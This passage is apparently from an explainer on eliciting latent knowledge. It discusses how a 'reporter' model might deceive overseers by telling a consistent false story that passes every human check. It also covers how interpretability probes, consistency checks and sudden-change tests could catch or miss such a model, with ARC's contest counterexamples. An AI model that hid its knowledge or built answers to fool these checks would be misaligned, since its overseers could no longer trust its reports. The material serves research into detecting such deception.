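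Trainers could also use the variety to check whether the model's answers fit together. A model that treated each record separately might predict that the statistics office will report 3% inflation, but also predict a fall in living standards that only 5% inflation could explain. Christiano and colleagues considered such checks for the vault. A reviewer might compare two nearly identical scenes, only one of which shows obvious tampering, and become suspicious if the reporter flagged tampering only in that one.

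A dishonest reporter could choose answers that pass every check a human can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, but they say their argument is far from watertight. They also leave open the possibility that, with the right checks, keeping a false story consistent would take more computation than telling the truth.

### Looking inside the model

The impossibility theorem concerns training that depends only on behaviour, so training that uses evidence from inside the model could avoid it. Mallen and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), look for patterns in a model's internal activity that robustly point to the truth. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to give feedback during training, and testing such methods on models in which researchers have deliberately hidden knowledge.

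A probe trained on resolved questions gets its labels from the same records used to score the model. Inside the model, one pattern might represent "prices rose by more than 4%" and another "the official figure will be above 4%". In ordinary years, when the official figure is accurate, the labels fit both patterns, so the probe could learn either one and would have the same ambiguity as the model it was meant to check.

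Researchers have proposed many ways to recognise a simulator by its structure. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues developed the problem, ran a contest for such ideas. The contest received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to the Center's *ELK prize results*, which also gives counterexamples to the main kinds of proposal.

Some entrants suggested checking whether the reporter's internals would help another model predict human behaviour, because a simulator's should. The center replied that a simulator's internals could be too scrambled to help, and the simulator could still be simpler than an honest reporter.

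Another proposal was to look for sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a robber takes one second to put a false picture in front of the camera, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the picture goes up between two frames. The situation has hardly changed since the ninth attempt, so an honest reporter should give nearly the same answer. A simulator would switch from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe", because observers could no longer see the trick. The test is appealing, but it requires a way to measure how much the world has changed, and changes in the predictor's internal state may be a poor measure. If the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters that state but describes a very different world.

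These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not that it usually would. The Alignment Research Center looks for methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal if it can describe one plausible model on which the proposal fails. A developer might reasonably use a probe that works on most models, if the developer has some evidence about the model in question. In 2021 Christiano estimated that there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

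Researchers could get better evidence by creating cases in which the record is wrong and they know the truth. They could build a simulated economy in which the computer stores every price and a simulated statistics office publishes its own estimate. They would train a forecaster and a probe only on periods when the estimate was accurate. Then they would introduce price caps and ask the forecaster how much prices had risen and what the office would publish. A forecaster that answered 5% and 3% would understand the difference and report it. If it answered 3% to both, the researchers could use the probe to look for a hidden estimate of 5% and check that estimate against the stored prices.

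The researchers could also train on some of the periods with price caps, using the stored prices as the correct answers. This would penalise a model for repeating the office's figure, but the model would still earn full marks by learning to say what the researchers know.
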